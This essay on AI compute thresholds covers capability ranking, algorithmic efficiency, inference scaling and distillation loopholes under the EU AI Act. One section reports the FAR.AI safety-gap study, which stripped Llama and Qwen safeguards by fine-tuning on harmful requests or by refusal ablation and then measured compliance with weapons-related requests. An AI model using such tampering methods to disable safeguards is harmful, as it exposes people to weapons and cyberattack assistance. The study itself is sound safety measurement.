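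This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, since university groups and hobbyists publish so many of them. But it shows only that a rule needs some quick filter. A short automated test could also serve as that filter, or a developer could show that its model is a minor variant of one that has already passed. Transformer rejects other filters, such as the number of users, because they track ability less closely and often aren't known until after deployment, which would be too late for open weights.

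Opponents of regulation also cite the interests of small developers, usually to argue against a low threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a draft bill from Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

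Sacks has a point about which companies will cross the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost a little over $3 million now, which a well-funded startup can afford. It could probably also pay for an evaluation, but proving that its safeguards are durable would be much harder. That is another reason not to require such proof on the basis of compute alone.

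Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, made a related objection to SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha* argues that models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model, so the threshold would come to cover many more developers. This is partly wrong for a fixed FLOP threshold, because better algorithms let a capable model stay below it, although cheaper hardware does bring more developers over it. The objection is stronger against a clause in some versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with abilities similar to those above the threshold.

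### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

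Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure and that regulators will have to update the thresholds, but they argue that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, the thresholds serve as a first filter, and a rough ranking is enough to separate the models that might be dangerous from the much larger number that almost certainly aren't.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports test results that give some idea of how well compute ranks models by dangerous capability. Models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family took the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on which random guessing would score 25%. Models rarely refuse to answer because the questions are mostly harmless. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula,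 with about 15 trillion training tokens for the two smaller Llama models, 15.6 trillion for the largest, and 18 trillion for Qwen.

| Model | Estimated compute | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 75% | 50% | 53% |
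| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 84% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 85% | 73% | 62% |

In biology, ranking the models by compute gives the same order as ranking them by score, although gaps of a point or two could be chance. In chemistry and in cybersecurity, only two neighbouring pairs are out of order. This is good evidence for the reply to Hooker, at least for models from the same year with similar designs.

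The table gives less support for any particular threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of these models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP, yet Qwen2.5 72B matched it in cybersecurity with about a fifth of the compute and was one point behind in biology. The biology test may be too easy to separate the best models, but that can't explain the cybersecurity scores, which had plenty of room to improve. Qwen also beat Llama by seven points in cybersecurity at both sizes where the two families used similar compute, while Llama did slightly better in chemistry. The most likely explanation is a difference in training data.

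A compute filter for open-weight models needs a threshold as well as a ranking. The threshold should be low enough to include many harmless models, because a later evaluation can clear a harmless model that was flagged but can't catch a dangerous one that was never evaluated. A threshold this low is acceptable only if the next step for flagged models is a capability evaluation, not full proof that their safeguards resist tampering.

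### What appears when safeguards come off

WMDP scores measure knowledge, and a model with a high score may still refuse harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI also measured how much refusals limited models' help with such requests. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation. The fine-tuning used either 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or harmless data. Refusal ablation edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing, and needs no training.

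They then asked each model open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded how often it complied. They multiplied this compliance rate by the WMDP score to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after tampering. These are the biology results for Llama, with the versions fine-tuned on harmful requests:

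| Model | Complied before | Complied after | Capability before | Capability after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap between the original and tampered models grows with size, except at 70B, where the original model already complied fairly often. For a trigger, capability after tampering matters more than the gap, because that is what an attacker gets. In Llama models, it rises with each increase in size. In Qwen models, it rises from 0.23 in the smallest model to 0.78 at 32B, then levels off (0.77 at 72B).

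Some of this growth has little to do with dangerous knowledge. The tampered 405B Llama scored about twice as high as the 1B, and nearly half of that increase came from its higher compliance rate. Refusal ablation mostly removes this effect. With that method, every model of 7B or more that the team managed to modify complied with at least 98% of the biology requests, so the remaining differences in score came from knowledge. A small gap also doesn't show that a model is safe. Qwen2.5 1.5B's gap was close to zero because the model complied with 75% of the biology requests before any tampering.

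The tampering also degraded larger models less. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the quality of the 1B Llama's answers to ordinary trivia questions from 80% to 58%, but lowered the 405B's only from 97% to 92%. There was no sign that the larger models' safeguards were harder to remove.

The released 1B and 405B models complied with 2% and 3% of requests, so anyone who tested only those versions would have found them about equally safe in biology. Training compute would have distinguished them, which is an advantage over careless evaluation, but an evaluator who tampered with the models first would also have found the difference.

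The experiment supports a trigger that covers larger models first, but it doesn't help much in choosing the threshold, because capability after tampering rises gradually with size, without a sudden jump. WMDP scores are also a rough measure of danger. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the scores could overstate it if models are worse at harmful questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP, and doing well on multiple-choice questions is far from giving practical help with a weapon. The researchers also measured size in parameters, which rells with compute for dense models trained on similar amounts of data but is a poor guide to compute for sparse models such as Kimi K2.

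### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The next day, a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported that McCandlish's figure includes later training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more.

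These models are closed, but they show that a threshold can be badly placed even when compute still ranks models reasonably well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler regarded 10^26 FLOP as the start of the range above the frontier. American states then wrote that number into law, and some of the most capable models in the world now fall below it. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left a hacking incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. The threshold may not be the whole explanation, since *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes SB 53 as narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

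Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Sacks would answer that Anthropic can also afford the compliance costs better than a startup can.

McCandlish's figures also cast doubt on earlier attempts to relate compute to ability. Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, so researchers have had to estimate it, and he says outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's. Estimates are more reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters and developers often publish the number of training tokens.

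## How cheaper training and longer reasoning age a fixed threshold

A compute threshold set in law stays fixed, but the training compute needed to build a model of a given ability keeps falling. Developers have also learned to improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer when it is used, which adds nothing to its training compute. Stronger models can therefore stay under the threshold, while more models of ordinary ability exceed it as training budgets grow.

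### Where the savings come from

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a given capability. It improves when developers find a better architecture (the design of the network), better data, or a better training recipe. The recipe includes how they adjust the model's parameters and how they split compute between making the model larger and training it on more text.

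The largest known gain in training efficiency came from a change in architecture. Older language models called LSTMs processed text one token at a time and carried a memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can use all the earlier tokens directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and Transformers. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that early Transformers reduced the compute needed by about 350-fold.

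Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half the compute. One exception came from the Chinchilla study, which found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. By the same extrapolation, correcting this reduced the compute needed nearly fourfold at 2023 budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, which has mattered more than their experiments suggest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) varied both data and model recipes, combining recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by 3.7. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from much larger scrapes of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognize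 text that improves a model. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, since they have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text.

Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pre-training compute. Distillation also saves compute.

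### How fast the requirement falls

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a line to their training compute over time. There are usually only a few such models, so the slope can be implausibly steep. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and performed similarly but used about five times as much training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

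A statistical model can use more of the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained several sizes of each Llama generation in the same way, so comparing the sizes gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. That estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of four, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to 50.

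For years the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year and a 22,000-fold reduction over the period. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 3,360-fold reduction, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which save more compute at larger scales.

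Developers had already made both changes by 2023, which is a problem for anyone projecting the old rate forward from then, because progress since has needed new improvements. The measured rate also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models trained on ever larger budgets grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twofold against an ordinary dense Transformer.

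Recent estimates that include some later training mostly show a faster fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. At the slow end, Patel and Han found 1.57-fold a year from data and recipes together in small training runs.

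Estimates can also look consistent when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, and notes that the last measures the cost of running models, not training them.

A halving time can be turned into a projection with this formula:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

C0 is the compute a capability needs at the start, t is the number of months since then, and h is the halving time in months. For a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, t is 42 by December 2026. If h is 8, the requirement has halved 5.25 times, to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If h is 17, which corresponds to the 63% annual gain, the requirement is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

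| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| MIRI (median) | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 4 × 10^20 FLOP |

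The last row is hard to believe. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do 4 × 10^20 operations in less than two weeks, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could train a match for GPT-4 that way. Rates measured over a year or two probably shouldn't be compounded for three and a half years. MIRI forecasts only one year ahead, with an interval from twofold to 200-fold. In a direct comparison in Epoch AI's article, gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge, which supports a slower rate of two- to fivefold a year.

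Even the slowest row is a problem for the EU threshold, because it puts the compute needed for the same capability at a fifth of 10^25 FLOP, less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested would last about 27 months if that compute halves every eight months, and one year at Epoch AI's rate.

*The Closing Window* (2026) says regulators must keep lowering the threshold if dangerous models become trainable below it. But lower thresholds cover many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. *The Closing Window* also warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough, regulating by compute would probably stop working.

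Lawmakers also could not easily make the adjustment automatic. The EU can revise its threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A formula would need a value for h, and the estimates in the table lead to requirements that differ by a factor of about 5,000.

### Ordinary models cross the line too

Training budgets have grown even as efficiency has improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. A company well behind the frontier can now afford a training run that only the leaders could pay for in 2023.

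Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks used less but can't rule out. It doesn't count fine-tuned variants separately. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now.

Very few of the 33 models have open weights. Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2 do, but most of the others are closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a durability requirement for published weights wouldn't apply to them. The list also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. An open-weight video model of that size would be a false alarm under a rule aimed at cyberattacks and biological weapons.

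Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

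Forecasts from 2025 showed the number of models above fixed compute thresholds rising quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81. Epoch AI's projection, which counts only notable models, was about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

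These forecasts may be too high. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a large run. Grok 4's pre-training used more data than any earlier model's, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests that the leading companies have relied less on size than forecasters expected.

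A fixed compute threshold can produce more misses and more false alarms over time. Suppose one developer trains an excellent hacking model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while another uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre customer service chatbot. A threshold between those two amounts covers the chatbot and misses the hacking model. As training becomes more efficient, a larger number of dangerous models can fall below the threshold, and as budgets grow, more companies can afford to train unremarkable models above it.

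The share of false alarms among models above the line depends on what the rule is meant to catch. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a 10^25 model looks less important each year. If the rule is instead meant to catch a fixed level of danger, the share of false alarms among covered language models could fall even while their number rises, because better methods make a typical 10^25 model trained today more capable than one from 2023.

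### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Some researchers propose a threshold set relative to the largest training run at the time, such as 10% of its compute. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. It labels any model above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale".

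A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models in 2030 exceed 10% of the largest run's compute, compared with a running total of more than 200 above 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold also suits the EU's aim of finding the most advanced models without repeatedly changing the law.

A threshold set at 10% of the largest training run would be a poor trigger for open-weight models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would therefore be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above Llama 3.1 405B and about 17 times the compute of Kimi K2. It would also rise as the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed falls threefold, the ratio between the threshold and the compute needed grows 15-fold each year. With a fixed threshold,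 that ratio would grow only threefold, because only the efficiency gains would widen it.

A threshold that depends on the size of competitors' largest training runs would also be hard for a developer to comply with, because companies rarely disclose those figures.

### Ability that comes from running a model longer

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. A model can use more compute at this stage by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, producing many answers and choosing the best, or working through a task in many steps. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, made this approach widely known. Its scores on a hard maths test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. This inference scaling happens after the developer has finished counting training compute.

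The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued early on that it could break compute thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on research suggesting that ten times more inference often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Ord offers this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

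A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The 0.7 weight is uncertain, and the research behind it is consistent with equivalent training compute anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. By the same rule, Kimi K2 would need only about six times its usual inference to match a model trained at the EU threshold.

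Ord doesn't think this works for every model or every task. Many methods of using more inference reach a plateau where extra compute stops helping, and getting past it takes research. A model at GPT-4's level might gain nothing from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But the plateaus have been moving further out. OpenAI showed o3 still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model used.

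The gains are also uneven, and are largest on tasks that take people a long time and on those where the model can check its answer, such as maths and programming. An attacker looking for a software flaw can run an exploit and see whether it works, so inference scaling probably helps more with hacking than with laboratory work in biology, where a test may take weeks and need equipment.

Regulators can't simply add inference compute to the training total, because inference depends on how someone uses the model. The same weights might answer a trivia question in a second or spend a week on one problem. As a possible fix, Ord suggests two thresholds: one at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for all models, and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models further trained to make good use of long reasoning. Ord admits that this is more complicated and gives fewer bright lines. It also has a weakness with open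 weights, because a developer could publish a model without the reasoning training and leave other people to add it.

Some inference also takes place during training, when a model generates or selects data for its successor. The Commission's guidelines already count much of that compute, but they leave out all the compute that users use to run the model after release.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU rules, the revoked American executive order or the UK's emerging code attaches a duty to inference. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen and add controls on the use of models, and assesses 20 such controls for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen already have a technical basis in products that major providers run. But the ratings assume a commercial provider. Many of the controls become ineffective when someone runs open weights on their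 own hardware, and fine-tuning removes the ones built into the model.

### What a user of open weights can spend

Ord argues that if a model is only impressive after a great deal of inference, its open weights are worth less to users, who have to pay for that inference, and the spread of dangerous capabilities matters less. The argument is persuasive for uses that need a model to run constantly, such as sending personalised scam messages to millions of people.

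The argument is less persuasive when an attacker needs to succeed only once. In his argument about thresholds, Ord himself allows that someone could concentrate a huge amount of inference on a few important tasks. This would probably take little compute compared with training. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K2 needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to process a token. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 times as much inference means 10 million tokens and about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is around a five-millionth of the compute Moonshot used for the main training run.

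An H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed would do that many operations in about half an hour. It would take more chip time in practice, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, long contexts add work, and a model with a trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip. Still, a small criminal group could probably rent enough hardware for a few such attempts. Whether the extra tokens would help depends on how soon the model reaches its plateau.

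A company serving a closed model can limit how long it reasons, but users of downloaded weights set their own limit. They can also apply methods that didn't exist when the developer released the model, so a performance plateau measured at release may not last. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how the model performs with far more inference than most users would pay for, and training compute doesn't measure that.

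## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

A developer can build a capable model using less training compute of its own by distilling a stronger model or starting from another model's weights. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models may quickly make the AI Act's compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

### How distillation works

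In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and has the teacher answer them. A teacher that reasons before answering also writes out its steps, which researchers call a reasoning trace. The developer filters out bad samples, for example by checking final answers or running the code, then trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token.

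Distillation saves compute because the teacher model has already done the compute-intensive search for solutions. A model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning makes many attempts, and most of the early ones fail, whereas the student model trains only on solutions that worked. If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also train the student on soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token the teacher produced. A customer of a closed model's API usually gets little more than the text.

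A student model learns only what is in its training data. A collection of maths and programming answers contains few refusals, so a student trained on it can gain much of the teacher's ability but almost none of the teacher's safeguards.

### What students gain and what it costs

In an early case from 2023, researchers had GPT-3.5 write millions of school maths problems with solutions and fine-tuned small models on them. Erben and colleagues report that this raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%, and GPT-3.5 itself scored 77%. Erben and colleagues caution that small models fine-tuned this way seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones outside the subject they were trained on.

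DeepSeek published a fuller comparison in January 2025. It generated about 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. It also trained the 32B Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's samples, to see whether that would work as well. The scores below are for AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The compute figures are estimates from the 6ND formula, and R1's figure also includes its later training.

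| Model | Estimated compute | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | over 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The 14B student kept more than 80% of its teacher's score on each test with about 40% of the compute. Nearly all of that compute went into Alibaba's pre-training. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the student's total. DeepSeek's method therefore needed very little compute for the reasoning training, but it did not reduce the compute needed for pre-training. A developer hoping to skip most of the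 pre-training as well would need to distil on a much larger scale.

### Three ways to count the compute

Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in producing a model trained on synthetic data: training the teacher, running it to produce the data, and training the student. Whether the student exceeds the threshold can depend on which of these a rule counts.

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold, to train a teacher model with 250 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student model, partly on the best quarter of 1 trillion tokens generated by the teacher. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP, so generating all 1 trillion takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

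| What the count includes | Student's total | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% |
| Also generating the data | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 15% |
| Also training the teacher | 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP | 315% |

The European Commission's guidelines require the middle figure if the synthetic data is private. If the company published the data, they require the lowest figure, because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The student model is far below the threshold in both cases.

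Counting the compute used to generate data will seldom change whether a student like this one crosses the threshold. The teacher would have to generate 18 trillion tokens, as much text as a whole pre-training run might use, to push the total over 10^25 FLOP. Counting this compute matters more when a model searches extensively to produce each training example. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as training on that move. A language model that learned in a similar way could use most of its compute to produce data.

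Under the guidelines, a developer that merges existing models, or starts training from an existing model's weights, must add the compute that went into those weights. A student that began as a copy of the hypothetical teacher would therefore start at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while one trained from scratch on the teacher's text would start at zero.

Although this looks inconsistent, counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would cause problems too. A teacher can serve many students as well as paying customers, and nobody knows what share of its training compute to assign to each student. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is secret. They would go further than the Commission and exclude the generation of any data that other developers could reuse, because such data resembles ordinary text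 and an auditor can't tell which model wrote it. They would still count computation tied to one training run, such as producing soft labels during training. But they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, and the Commission followed that recital.

### Outputs bought from another company

The guidelines have no separate rule for a developer that buys a teacher model's outputs through an API. But their rule on private synthetic data isn't limited to computation on the developer's own chips. The natural reading is that the developer must count the compute the seller used to generate the text, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

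The buyer knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many parameters the seller's model has. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware records don't help, because the buyer can't inspect the machines that generated the tokens. The guidelines' 30% margin of error is therefore hard to meet when the seller keeps the model's size secret. In the invented example, this uncertainty would be harmless, because a teacher with anywhere from 50 billion to 500 billion active parameters would put the student's total between 1.1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model already at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same uncertainty could determine whether the total crosses the threshold.

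### Model reuse as a loophole

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) group distillation with two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one early in training, and the new one can later surpass it. One kickstarted agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and ended up performing 42% better. Reincarnation, which uses an earlier agent to speed up the training of its successor, cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15 and the compute needed to beat it by a factor of 2 to 5.

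Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could use distillation and other reuse methods to avoid a compute threshold. A developer with a model just under the threshold could improve it through reuse instead of training a bigger model that would cross it. This seems a limited danger with distillation, since a student that only imitates its teacher rarely ends up much better than the teacher. The second way is more worrying, because a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a model below the threshold that it does release. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased model an "incognito" teacher, and say that whether this works depends on how well regulators verify compute and look for undeployed models.

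The Commission's guidelines partly close that route. They treat a model as placed on the EU market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. A secret teacher model might qualify, and its developer would then have to assess and reduce its risks. But those duties would apply to the teacher, which stays on the developer's servers, rather than to the student model that people download.

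Pistillo and Villalobos propose two changes to the law. One would cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold, regardless of how much compute the student used. The other would lower the threshold for reused models to account for the compute that reuse saves. They estimate that saving at up to tenfold, which would bring the threshold down to as little as 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the United States.

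The tenfold figure is a high estimate, because it comes partly from students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size and don't necessarily perform as well. Microsoft's Orca used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and the small model MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's, but neither ratio shows that the student matched its teacher. In a comparison that held performance constant, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. All these cases are from 2024 or earlier.

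The teacher rule would cover the student model in the invented example, which falls far short of the threshold under the Commission's count. It would also cover almost any new language model, because the web is full of text written by models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Even a tiny model fine-tuned on a few thousand chatbot answers would fall under the rule. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum amount of teacher data, and the student model's developer would need to know the teacher's compute, which most companies keep secret.

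The lower threshold is easier to apply. At 10^24 FLOP, it would cover Kimi K2 and GLM-5 if their developers had used distillation. A developer might find it simpler to assume that the lower threshold applies than to prove that it used no distillation. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 FLOP, and the number has surely grown. The number would be manageable if crossing the threshold led only to an evaluation.

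Erben and colleagues also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than one built from scratch, with savings of 20% to 76%. Because the Commission's guidelines count the compute behind reused weights, a developer can't use expansion to reset the total to zero. But the efficiency gain remains, so an expanded model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as an ordinary one well above 10^25. When a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from existing ones, Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would use the largest figure, 10^25, while the Commission would add them up to 10^26.

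### When a modified model counts as new

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator of such a change, the guidelines use a compute threshold for the modification, set at a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who can't determine or estimate the original compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present.

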